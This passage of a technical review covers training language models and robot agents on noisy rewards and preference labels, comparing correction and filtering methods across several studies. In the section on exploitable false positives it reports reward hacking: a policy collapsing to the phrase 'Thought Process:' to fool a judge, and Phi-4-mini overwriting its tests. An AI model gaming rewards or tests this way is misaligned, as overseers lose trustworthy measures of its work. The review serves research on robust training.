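In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on labels taken from the model's own answers. The labels were all supposed to be wrong, yet the model came within 5% of its clean-label accuracy on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang checked those labels in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that 8 of the first 20 they sampled were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and in other cases the checker failed to match two equal expressions.

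Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to every problem, used a symbolic checker to compare each label with those answers, and had GPT-5 judge the labels that still appeared wrong. Finally, they checked 100 labels by hand and found no classification errors. In total, they removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

Training on these labels alone left the model 9.0 points behind clean training on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another school competition. Averaged over five benchmarks, the gap grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 with 100%. Training on wrong labels also reduced the range of problems the model could solve. The trained model did better than the untrained one when each had one attempt per problem, but worse when they had several.

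Zhu and Kang conclude that earlier claims of robustness to noise are invalid. They found correct labels in data that was supposed to be entirely wrong, which undermines the claim that training on entirely wrong labels works almost as well as clean training. This finding doesn't affect Lv and colleagues' experiment, which flipped rewards instead of using these labels. Zhu and Kang object to that experiment because random flips are a poor model of rule-based checkers, which always give the same verdict on the same answer.

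### Five algorithms and a set of database queries

Zhu and Kang next made half of the labels wrong and compared ordinary GRPO with five alternatives:

- Dr. GRPO.
- DAPO, which discards groups whose rewards are all equal and relaxes one of the clipping limits.
- TIS, which adds to DAPO a correction for differences between the system that generates answers and the one that trains on them.
- SAPO, which adapts the clipping.
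- PGFC, which is Cai and colleagues' forward correction.

All five methods scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean labels, and none beat GRPO with noisy labels by more than 2 points on every benchmark. The forward correction failed even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true noise rate.

The primes question shows why the true rate was not enough. If half of the answer keys are wrong, the overall false negative rate is 50%, and the forward correction gives accepted answers a weight of +0.5 and rejected ones −0.5. If the key for this question has 58 instead of 77, every 58 gets +0.5 and every 77 gets −0.5, so the correction still favours the wrong answer. No individual question has a false negative rate of 50%, because the checker accepts every right answer to half of the questions and none to the other half.

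To test whether human mistakes have the same effect, Zhu and Kang used BIRD, a dataset for training models to translate questions into database queries. They sampled 600 training examples and found errors in 372 (62%). One author corrected each faulty example and another checked the correction. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions, and tested them on a separately corrected benchmark.

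The models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected ones. The forward correction did not consistently help. Models trained with it still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on the corrected examples, and GPT-OSS-120B did significantly worse with it than with ordinary GRPO.

The BIRD experiment is strong evidence that human annotation errors do harm, but it tests the correction less exactly. Zhu and Kang set the correction's noise rate to 0.62, the share of faulty examples. This equals the false negative rate only if the checker rejects every correct query on every faulty example. A wrong reference query can sometimes return the same result as a correct one, so the true rate may have been lower.

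### Random flips and stable wrong answers

The studies that found training tolerant of noise mostly used a different kind of error from those that found noise destructive. When random flips affect a minority of verdicts, the right answer still earns more reward on average, so the model still learns it, but if the reference answer is wrong, further training only teaches the model the wrong answer.

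The model can also easily match labels taken from its own mistakes. Zhu and Kang found that the average training reward was 149% higher with wrong labels than with clean ones, while the policy's outputs lost variety faster. They describe this as a confirmation bias loop, in which training rewards the model for mistakes it already tends to make.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared "active" wrong labels, which the policy can produce, with "inactive" ones, which it almost never produces. For the primes question, a key of 58 is active. If the key were a meaningless string, no answer would match it, so every reward would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the question. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems. The table shows its average score on six maths benchmarks, which was 24.8 before this training.

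| Share of wrong labels | Inactive labels | Active labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Active labels did more harm, and at 90% they left the model worse than it was before training. At 50%, the difference was small on maths but 8.1 points on three benchmarks from other fields.

At the 50% rate, Yang and colleagues also tried four standard ways of handling noisy labels. All four improved the maths score slightly when the labels were inactive, meaning that the policy could not produce them, but only one did when the labels were active. The largest change was for small-loss selection, which trains on the examples with the lowest loss, assuming their labels are probably right. It gained 0.5 points with inactive labels and lost 17.4 with active ones. In GRPO, a low loss often just means that all the answers in a group got the same reward. Testing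 only with inactive labels would have made small-loss selection look slightly helpful, even though it fails badly with active ones.

Online label refinement replaces a label with the policy's most common answer once that answer has become more frequent and stayed the most common over several updates. With half the labels wrong, it raised the maths score from 36.1 to 44.9 when the wrong labels were inactive and from 35.5 to 41.9 when they were active. It works because training on correctly labelled problems also improves the policy's answers to mislabelled ones. However, the supporting theory assumes the right answer is initially more likely than the wrong label. If the policy consistently prefers a wrong answer, the method could adopt it as the label.

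Active wrong labels are not always so harmful. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. On maths and science, Qwen models still improved with up to 70% of the labels corrupted. Llama models on the same subjects, and a Qwen model on graph problems, did worse once half the labels were wrong.

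Part of the disagreement with Zhu and Kang comes from the choice of baseline. The result with 70% wrong labels is a gain over the untrained model, whereas Zhu and Kang measured the loss compared with clean training. A model can do better than the first baseline and worse than the second. Rahman and colleagues also kept only problems that the model had solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so it could already produce the right answer to every one.

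The policy's earlier training also affects how well it tolerates noise. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama's training reward on maths rose almost equally fast regardless of how many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising answers. After further pretraining on maths text and fine-tuning on worked reasoning, however, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model did learn with 70% of the labels wrong. Gupta and Joshi attribute the conflicting findings to the type of noise, but these results show that the same type can be tolerable for one policy and damaging for another.

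### What the corrections have not faced

According to Gupta and Joshi, the corrections from Cai and colleagues and from El Mansouri and colleagues had not been tested against an exploitable false positive by September 2026. Zhu and Kang's labels come closest to this, since the policy could produce the wrong answers and training rewarded it for doing so. But each wrong label applies to only one question, whereas an opening phrase that fools a judge can work on every question. Yang and colleagues tested their label refinement only on wrong labels, and it would not help with a judge that ignores the answer.

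Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the judge was vulnerable to generic openings, and 94% of the policy's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:". If the judge accepts all of these, its false positive rate is at least 94% and J is at most 0.06. The backward correction would then multiply the differences between rewards by at least about 17, and "Thought Process:" would still get one of the highest rewards.

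They found only seven studies that tested any defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning. One of these defences checks the policy's internal activations for signs of a shortcut and reduces the advantage of outputs that show them. In a coding environment where Phi-4-mini had learned to overwrite its tests, this cut hacking from 99.9% to 24.9% of outputs and raised the share of problems solved from 1.2% to 12.0%. The activations let the method treat two accepted outputs differently, which a correction based only on the verdict and overall error rates cannot do.

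## Whether noise-robust preference learning works on realistic preference errors

When a reward model learns from comparisons, wrong labels introduce errors before any policy trains on the reward. Most tests of noise-robust methods flip these labels at random. On simulated robots, one leading method failed completely when the wrong labels followed certain patterns, but did better under other patterns than under random flips. For language models, most of the evidence comes from injected noise.

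Random flips can do more lasting harm in preference data than in a verifier's verdicts. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) flipped 30% of preference labels, trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on them and optimised a policy against it with PPO. The policy's score from a separate gold model fell late in training, but kept improving when the labels were intact. Random errors in preference data can become systematic errors in the reward, because a reward model that has memorised a flipped label repeats the mistake on similar answers. A verifier that errs at random may instead judge the same answer correctly the next time.

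### Filtering labels and correcting the loss

*RIME* (2024) filters out labels that disagree with the current reward model. It was designed for agents such as simulated robots, where a teacher compares two short clips of the agent's behaviour and a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from the choices. The filter works in four steps:

1. The current reward model predicts the probability that each clip wins.
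2. RIME measures the KL divergence between this prediction and the recorded label, which for a firm choice is −ln(predicted probability of the recorded winner).
3. It keeps labels with a low divergence, and removes or flips labels with a high one.
4. The reward model trains on the result, and the process repeats with the updated model.

Suppose the filter discards labels with a divergence above 1. If the better clip leads by 2 points, the model gives it an 88% chance of winning. The filter then keeps a correct label, which has a divergence of 0.13, and discards a wrong one, which has a divergence of 2.13. If the lead is only 0.2 points, the better clip has a 55% chance of winning, and the filter keeps a wrong label because its divergence is only 0.80.

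RIME adjusts its filtering threshold as the agent reaches new situations, and gives the reward model a warm start so that its early predictions are usable. The method still depends on wrong labels conflicting with what the reward model has learned. If the model has learned the teacher's mistakes, the filter will remove correct labels instead.

Robust DPO corrects the loss and keeps every label. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using the policy's own probabilities to score each answer:

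score(y) = β · ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

L(chosen, rejected) = −ln σ(score(chosen) − score(rejected))

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) modifies this loss for labels that flip with a known probability ε below one half. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as:

L_robust = [(1 − ε) · L(chosen, rejected) − ε · L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the better answer leads by 2 points. The ordinary loss is 0.13 if the label is correct and 2.13 if it is flipped. The robust loss is −0.54 and 2.79, which averages back to the clean value:

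0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 ≈ 0.13

This is the backward correction with both error rates equal to ε, so J is 1 − 2ε. It raises the variance in the same way. *Provably Robust DPO* proves, for a simplified class of policies and data with good coverage, that the policy's shortfall is at most on the order of √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), where d is the number of policy parameters and n is the number of pairs. With 40% of labels flipped, matching the bound for clean labels takes 25 times as many pairs.

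The correction assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong. If a share p of annotators choose the better answer and the method uses ε, the loss trains the policy towards a preference of:

corrected share = (p − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose 20% of all labels are wrong, but annotators choose a confident wrong answer over a hedged right one 70% of the time. On those pairs, the share of labels favoring the right answer, p, is 0.3, and the corrected share is (0.3 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 17%. The correction therefore raises the preference for the wrong answer from 70% to 83%.

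### Flips that follow a pattern

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on both random and patterned flips. They used three simulated robots: Walker, which has two legs, HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner, and Quadruped. A scripted teacher always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and they then flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of its labels. The main kinds of flip were:

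- **Uniform:** every pair has the same chance of a flip.
- **Similarity:** flips are more likely when the two clips are alike.
- **Feature size:** flips depend on how much the clips differ in the forces applied at the joints.
- **Uncertainty:** flips fall on the pairs whose predicted rewards are closest, so they move as the reward model learns.
- **Hybrid:** flips depend on uncertainty combined with similarity or feature size.

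Each setting had five runs. The table shows the average final return for three contrasting settings. Final return is the true reward that the trained agent earned in an episode.

| Kind of flip | Walker, 30% | HalfCheetah, 40% | Quadruped, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 362.7 | 308.5 | 575.1 |
| Similarity | 516.8 | 270.3 | 443.3 |
| Feature size | 624.7 | 114.4 | 567.9 |
| Uncertainty | 498.4 | 2.2 | 459.7 |
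| Hybrid of uncertainty and similarity | 368.6 | 0.04 | 326.1 |
| Hybrid of uncertainty and feature size | 337.6 | 79.1 | 478.5 |

On HalfCheetah, RIME performed reasonably well with 40% uniform flips but learned nothing under one hybrid type of noise at the same rate. On Walker, RIME handled flips tied to feature size much better than uniform ones. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can detect such flips because they share a visible feature.

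Across all noise rates and all eight kinds of patterned flip, the return was lower than under uniform flips in 30 of 32 comparisons on HalfCheetah, 24 of 32 on Quadruped and 11 of 32 on Walker. Results varied just as widely on the robot arm tasks that Li and colleagues added. On the button-pressing task with 40% of labels wrong, the return was 1,238 under uniform flips, 2,907 under feature-size flips and 68 under uncertainty flips.

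With only five runs, many of the smaller differences are uncertain. On Quadruped at 10% noise, the standard deviation between runs was 270 under uniform flips and 179 under the similarity hybrid, so the gap of 249 between their averages could be chance. The two contrasts on Walker and HalfCheetah are larger relative to the variation between runs. Li and colleagues also tried several mixes for the feature-size hybrid and chose one separately for each robot and noise rate, which may exaggerate how hard that hybrid is.

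Wrong labels that get past the filter don't always do much harm. Li and colleagues designed one kind of flip to fool RIME by choosing the wrong labels with the lowest divergence from the reward model's predictions. On HalfCheetah, the return fell to 25.6 at a 40% flip rate. On Walker, however, these flips did less harm than uniform ones at every rate. A wrong label with a low divergence often concerns two clips with similar predicted rewards, and if their true rewards are also similar, confusing them matters little.

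### The filter compared with no filter

A low return may come from the noise itself or from how a method's filter handles it. Li and colleagues therefore ran three methods without an explicit filter, PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, on the same labels. Under the hybrid noise that reduced RIME's return on HalfCheetah to 0.04, PEBBLE reached 280.1 and RUNE 240.2. PEBBLE had scored 233.8 under uniform flips, so the hybrid noise was no harder for it. RIME probably failed because of how its filter handled these errors.

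Li and colleagues report that RIME was not consistently the best of the four methods in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. The final returns in their tables are more favourable to it:

| Robot | Another method had a higher final return | RIME had the highest final return |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 26 of 32 settings | 6 of 32 |
| Walker | 16 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Quadruped | 9 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

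If the four methods were equally good, each would come first about a quarter of the time. RIME came first more often than that on two of the three robots. It came first in 6 of the 12 settings with uniform flips (50%) and 39 of the 84 with patterned flips (46%), so its rank depended more on the robot than on whether the flips were uniform. However, rankings don't show how badly a method lost, and RIME's worst failures all came from patterned flips.

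Knowing what kind of mistakes the teacher makes can help. For similarity flips on Walker, Li and colleagues dropped the pairs most likely to be mislabeled before applying RIME. This consistently beat RIME alone when they also knew the noise rate. With 30% or 40% of labels wrong, even keeping only the half of the pairs least likely to be mislabeled worked better than RIME's own filtering. But working out which pairs a teacher gets wrong is much of the problem.

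### A vision-language model as the teacher

Li and colleagues also collected labels, without deliberately corrupting them, from three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images as well as text. In CartPole, the model had to choose which of two images showed the more upright pole. They then repeated the training with uniform flips at each model's measured error rate. Returns closer to zero are better here.

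| Teacher | Wrong labels | Return with the teacher's labels | Return with uniform flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| 32 billion parameters | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| 72 billion parameters | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |

The smallest teacher mislabeled almost half the pairs, yet its labels still trained a working policy, while labels flipped uniformly at random at the same rate did not. Most of its mistakes were on pairs of images in which the pole leaned at similar angles. Suppose 90% of the pairs were nearly identical and the teacher labeled those at random, but it mislabeled only 8% of the rest. Its overall error rate would be 45% + 0.8% = 45.8%, even though it could reliably distinguish good positions from bad ones.

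Errors on nearly identical pairs cost little because they barely change the reward model. Imagine a simple reward of −w × lean, where w is the penalty per degree. When the model trains on one comparison, the pull on w is:

pull = (1 − predicted probability of the recorded winner) × difference in lean

A label that wrongly ranks a lean of 2.1° above one of 2.0° pulls the model by about 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 in the wrong direction. When the model is still undecided, a correct label on leans of 2° and 12° pulls it by about 0.5 × 10 = 5, enough to offset 100 such mistakes. Uniform flips do more damage because they also reverse the labels on clear pairs.

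This reasoning requires the clips to be alike in what determines the reward, but clips that look alike may differ in it. In Soccer, where a robot arm has to push a ball into a goal, one teacher failed to notice that the ball was already in the goal, a small difference between the two images that decided the task. The three teachers were wrong on 46.3%, 35.6% and 29.6% of the Soccer pairs, and no policy trained on either their labels or uniformly flipped labels solved the task.

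The two larger teachers also complicate the CartPole result, because their labels produced worse policies than labels with uniform flips at the same low error rates. But each of these teachers had only one run, which is too few to tell whether its mistakes were more harmful than uniform flips or the run went badly by chance.

### Language models under injected and native noise

Three methods address language models, a setting closer to ordinary preference training. *CleanRM* (October 2026) estimates error rates for each example. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that record how strongly an annotator prefers one answer. Zhang, Jing and colleagues propose collaborative reward modelling, in which two reward models select training pairs for each other. The studies differ in whether they added noise to the labels or relied on errors already in the data,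 and in whether they trained a policy afterwards.

| Study | Noise in the training labels | Policy training |
|---|---|---|
| *CleanRM* | Injected, at a rate that varies by example | GRPO, 20 steps |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | Injected shifts or random replacements | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Native errors alone, or with 20% or 40% random flips added | PPO and DPO |

*CleanRM* created noise that varied by example by training a reward model on the original labels and using its predictions to set each label's chance of flipping. The method kept 5% of the original labels as clean feedback. On HelpSteer, a set of rated answers, ordinary training on the noisy labels gave an R² of −0.187, which is worse than always predicting the average. The full method reached 0.343, and a version with one error rate for the whole dataset reached 0.100. On two other datasets, the single-rate version achieved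 40% and 25% of the full method's gain.

This suggests that correcting with a single error rate can leave much of the damage. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of estimating a separate rate for each example, because the simpler version also had to use the same rate for false positives and false negatives. The injected errors may also be unusually easy to estimate, since they come from a reward model's predictions and the estimator is a similar model. Human errors may not follow a pattern that a reward model can compute.

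*CleanRM* then trained two policies with its reward models and had another language model score their safety. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Qwen3-8B scored 0.794 after training with the corrected reward model and 0.665 with the uncorrected one. But training lasted only 20 steps, to avoid over-optimisation. In CHERRL's six runs with planted biases, reward hacking began no earlier than step 68. The result shows that the corrected reward model is better early in training, but gives little evidence about whether a policy would later exploit that model's remaining errors.

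Afsharrad and colleagues added two kinds of noise to the labels in HelpSteer2, which run from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Random noise replaced a label with any of the seven levels, and what they call systematic shift noise moved a label one level up or down. The table gives the reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, which was 84.3% without added noise.

| Labels affected | Shift of one level | Random replacement |
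|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Shifting every label did no measurable harm, but this is weak evidence of robustness to systematic errors. The direction of each shift was random, so the shifts averaged out to zero for most labels. A shift can also turn a slight preference into a tie, but never into the opposite preference. An annotator who always favours longer answers would err in a consistent direction and reverse some preferences, which would be more harmful.

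The random replacements were also milder than their rates suggest. When a label that favors one answer is replaced, the new label has a 3 in 7 chance of favoring the other, so replacing 25% of the labels reverses only about 11% of clear preferences. Tolerating 25% random replacement is therefore a much weaker result than tolerating 25% flips.

### Robust losses on the original labels

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on three preference datasets, both as published and with some preference labels randomly flipped. One of their baselines applies the robust DPO loss to a reward model. Their own method trains two reward models, each on the pairs that have the lowest loss under the other. Both start each pass with the easier pairs so that neither falls behind. The table shows average accuracy on held-out comparisons.

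| Added flips | Standard reward model | Robust DPO loss | Collaborative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 74.1% | 76.9% |
| 20% | 67.8% | 70.0% | 74.2% |
| 40% | 62.8% | 62.3% | 68.2% |

The collaborative method improved on the standard model by 4.3 points with only native errors and by 5.4 to 6.4 points with added flips. This is some of the better evidence that a method tested on random flips also helps on ordinary data. But part of the gain without flips could come from ordering the pairs by difficulty, because a single model trained in that order without filtering also improved on the standard one.

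The robust DPO loss helped a little with no added flips and with 20% of labels flipped, but not with 40% flipped, even though it was designed for random flips. High variance is one likely reason. Native errors may be another, since they raise the total error rate above the injected rate. If a quarter of the original labels were already wrong, flipping 40% of all labels would leave 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 45% wrong. The loss divides by one minus twice the assumed error rate, so setting that rate to 40% would make it divide by 0.2 instead of 0.1.

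The same experiments show why filtering by a model's own loss is risky. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, Zhang and colleagues let a single reward model filter its own training pairs. With 40% of the labels flipped, its accuracy on RewardBench was 67.6%, compared with 71.5% for a model trained in the same order without filtering and 74.4% for the collaborative method. Even when they flipped no labels, self-filtering was worse than no filtering. A model that selects its own data tends to keep the labels that match its mistakes, and RIME's filter carries the same risk.

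Results are mixed on how far the gains carry over to policies trained with DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the collaborative method's policy and how often it preferred the one trained with robust DPO. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Added flips | Arena-Hard: collaborative, robust DPO | MT-Bench: collaborative, robust DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33%, 28% | 51%, 26% |
| 20% | 32%, 23% | 34%, 30% |
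| 40% | 46%, 19% | 59%, 30% |

On Arena-Hard, most of the collaborative method's advantage appeared only after the researchers added many flips, so testing with 40% added flips alone would have greatly overstated its benefit on the original data. On MT-Bench, the advantage was almost as large without added flips as with 40%. Neither benchmark measures whether the policies exploited the remaining errors.

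### What annotators disagree about

None of these studies measured how human errors depend on the features of an answer. Li and colleagues leave that to future user studies. Zhang and colleagues list estimated noise rates from a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler, ranging from 15–37% for MT-Bench to 35.5–41.9% for SHP, a dataset of preferences collected from Reddit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. A user of robust DPO could therefore pick very different values of ε depending on the source, even if one value fit every pair.

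Some disagreement between annotators is reasonable rather than mistaken. *CleanRM* contrasts two pairs of responses. In the first, a user asks to move a meeting to 10 am and one response moves it to 2 pm, so annotators should agree. In the second, one response offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, so annotators may reasonably differ. Such differences remain among experienced people. Afsharrad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Alipour and colleagues in which experienced Reddit moderators disagreed substantially about the same content.

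A uniform correction treats this kind of disagreement as noise. If 70% of annotators prefer the practical response and ε is 0.3, the corrected share is (0.7 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 100%, so the policy learns that everyone prefers the practical response. A filter can have the same effect by removing the labels that disagree with the majority.

The native labels that Zhang and colleagues found hardest to learn also look more systematic than random. They sorted HH-RLHF pairs by average loss and gave examples of high-loss pairs. In one, the annotator preferred advice on stealing a neighbour's jewellery to a response that declined. In another, the annotator preferred "What do you want to know?" to detailed advice on caring for a cat. The annotator in the jewellery example may have been rewarding compliance, in which case similar requests would produce the same error. The pairs whose loss fluctuated most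 during training included many whose two responses people find hard to tell apart.

Removing difficult labels helped in this dataset. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on all the pairs and another on the half with the lowest loss, then used each to train a policy. Against reference responses on harmlessness, the policy from the selected half won 64.3% of comparisons and lost 17.7%, while the policy from the full data won 40.3% and lost 20.7%. On helpfulness, using the selected half raised wins from 32.0% to 40.7%. The errors in this dataset occurred naturally, and filtering improved the trained policy. But GPT-4 judged the responses, so moving the policy toward a preference that GPT-4 shares with the majority of annotators would count as an improvement even where the minority had good reason to disagree.

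## Measuring how well one testbed predicts another

Researchers can check whether one test predicts another by running the same methods on both and comparing the results. Comparisons across hundreds of image classification models found that success on synthetic tests often predicted success on real data poorly. Studies of reward errors have mostly tested each method on only one kind of error, so few of their results can be compared this way.

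### Running the same methods on every testbed

The experimenter fixes a set of methods and trains the same policy with each one on four testbeds: random flips, a planted error that the policy can exploit, a learned proxy with a gold model, and a reward with natural errors. Each testbed also needs a run with the flawed reward and no remedy, and another with the correct reward or the best available repair. These runs give the share of the damage that a method undoes:

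recovery = (score with the method − score without it) / (score with the correct reward − score without the method)

If the policy scores 60% with the flawed reward, 80% with the correct one and 70% with the method, the method recovers 50% of the loss. This measure puts accuracies and gold scores on a common scale, but it is unreliable when the error does little harm. Zhang's leaky tests lowered the score by only 0.20 points, so a method that gained 0.1 points by chance would appear to recover half of the loss.

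To keep the comparison fair, the experimenter should tune each method on the synthetic testbeds and use the same settings on the natural one, because someone who relies on a synthetic test has no natural results to tune on. The experimenter should also run each method with the correct reward, since a method that improves training in general would look robust on every testbed.

The recoveries in this table are invented.

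| Method | Random flips | Planted error | Learned proxy | Natural error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | −10% | 5% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 0% | 20% | 25% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| D | 30% | 40% | 15% | 0% |
| E | 20% | 70% | 30% | 20% |
| Average | 40% | 30% | 22% | 17% |

The averages show that random flips overstate how much these methods help with the natural error. To compare the order of the methods, the experimenter can use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones:

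rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. The ranks under random flips and the natural error differ by 3, 0, 2, 1 and 2, so their correlation is 1 − 6 × 18 / 120 = 0.1. The correlation with the natural error is 0.3 for the planted error and 0.8 for the learned proxy.

A user may care more about how much less damage a wrong choice repairs. Choosing by random flips leads to A, which repairs 10% of the natural damage. Choosing by the planted error leads to E, which repairs 20%, and choosing by the learned proxy leads to C, which repairs 30%.

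### Why five methods prove little

With only five methods, the correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence for the learned proxy. If two rankings were unrelated, all 120 possible orders of five methods would be equally likely. One order matches perfectly and one is the exact reverse, so perfect agreement has a two-sided p-value of 2/120, or 1.7%. Swapping one neighbouring pair lowers the correlation to 0.9 and raises the p-value to 8.3%, above the usual 5% threshold. At a correlation of 0.8, the p-value is 13%.

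With four methods, even perfect agreement has a p-value of 2/24, or 8.3%, so no result can pass the test. With ten methods, a correlation of about 0.65 is enough to pass. Failing the test doesn't show that transfer is absent, so the 0.1 for random flips is just as inconclusive.

Extra seeds and noise rates make each method's score more precise but don't increase the number of methods compared. The robot experiments by Li, Kethireddy and Das, for example, covered many settings but only four methods, too few to establish how well the ranking under one kind of flip predicts the ranking under another. Two closely related methods, such as the backward and forward corrections, also add less evidence than two unrelated ones would.

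Chance variation between runs also lowers the correlation. The experimenter can measure this variation by repeating one testbed with new seeds. If the rankings from the original and repeated runs correlate at only 0.6, a correlation of 0.5 with a different testbed is close to the most anyone could expect.

### Synthetic and natural shifts in images

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) made this kind of comparison with 204 image classifiers, including 78 ordinary models and 86 that used some technique to improve robustness, under 213 test conditions. The synthetic conditions used existing images altered with noise, blur, artificial fog or small adversarial changes. The natural conditions used unmodified images from seven test sets, including ImageNetV2, a newly collected replica of the standard ImageNet test set.

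More accurate classifiers usually do better on every test set, which would make the tests seem to agree about robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore measured:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted images − accuracy expected from the model's score on ordinary images

They estimated the expected accuracy by fitting a curve to the ordinary models. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy fell by 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for the first.

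Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and at −0.05 with robustness to adversarial changes. The first correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation. With over a hundred models, such a correlation can be statistically significant and still be nearly useless for choosing a method.

Some pairs of tests agreed more closely than these averages suggest. Classifiers trained against adversarial changes were also more consistent across neighbouring video frames, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video test. But among models with the same architecture, ResNet-50, the adversarially trained ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the models they came from. Their accuracy fell less than expected because it started lower. A method for handling noisy rewards could look robust for the same reason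 if it lowers the score under correct rewards.

Other work from the same period mostly agreed. Taori and colleagues report that Djolonga and colleagues reached much the same conclusions with 40 models. But Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on artificially altered images helped classifiers recognise paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. Taori and colleagues put the effective robustness of one such model at 11.2 points.

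### Synthetic and real label errors

Experiments on mislabelled training data are closer to the problem of noisy rewards. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) compared random labels with errors from web searches. They searched for images by class name and had three to five people check whether each result matched its label. They then replaced between 0% and 80% of the images in two clean datasets with wrongly labelled web images. For the synthetic version, they gave the same share of the original images a random wrong label.

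The table shows how many percentage points each method gained over ordinary training on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car images labeled by model, averaged over ten noise levels. These results are for classifiers pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | Random labels | Web labels |
|---|---|---|
| MentorMix | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| MentorNet | 5.9 | 0.2 |
| Mixup | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Weight decay | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Dropout | 1.7 | 1.4 |
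| Bootstrap | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| S-Model | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The rank correlation is 0.63, below the 0.79 needed for statistical significance with seven methods. MentorNet accounts for nearly all of the disagreement, falling from second place to sixth while the other six keep their order. It gives less weight to high-loss examples. Wrong web images resemble the class more closely than randomly mislabelled ones do, so their loss probably stands out less. Loss-based filtering of preference labels and of wrong answer keys failed in a similar way. However, MentorNet did help on the other dataset, Mini-ImageNet, where it gained 0.6 points with random labels and 0.8 with web labels.

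On Stanford Cars, ordinary training reached 82.4% accuracy with web labels and 70.0% with random labels, so methods for handling label noise had less lost accuracy to recover with web labels. Jiang and colleagues conclude that web noise is less harmful than random noise but harder for current methods to overcome.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion about harm when they studied human labeling mistakes in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. They paid three workers to label each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time. For a harder test, they used a wrong label for every image that at least one worker had mislabeled, which made 40% of the labels wrong.

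The synthetic labels had the same confusion matrix as the human ones. If workers labeled 25% of trucks as automobiles, 25% of trucks also had that wrong label in the synthetic set, but those trucks were picked at random. The table shows test accuracy for four of the methods with 40% wrong labels.

| Method | Synthetic labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| Forward correction | 86.9% | 79.8% |
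| CAL | 85.8% | 85.4% |
| Divide-Mix | 92.9% | 92.6% |

CAL, which allows error rates to differ between groups of images, did slightly worse than ordinary training when the labels were synthetic but 7.7 points better when they were human. Of the eight methods with results for both kinds of label, it ranked last with synthetic labels and second with human ones. The correlation between the two rankings across all eight methods is about −0.06.

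Apart from Divide-Mix, the methods scored within 1.2 points of each other with synthetic labels. Chance could have produced much of that ranking, so these results don't show that the synthetic test reliably reverses the order. With human labels, the same methods were 7.7 points apart. The synthetic test mostly failed to separate methods that differed considerably on real mistakes, but it did identify the best method, Divide-Mix, which came first with both kinds of label.

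On CIFAR-100, no method's results differed by more than 1.3 points between human and synthetic labels, so real errors are not always harder than synthetic ones. Wei and colleagues studied human confusions, while Jiang and colleagues studied search errors, and the two groups used different synthetic labels. Matching the confusion matrix is a stricter comparison than assigning wrong labels uniformly, but it still did not reproduce what made the human errors difficult.

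### Where the comparison with rewards fails

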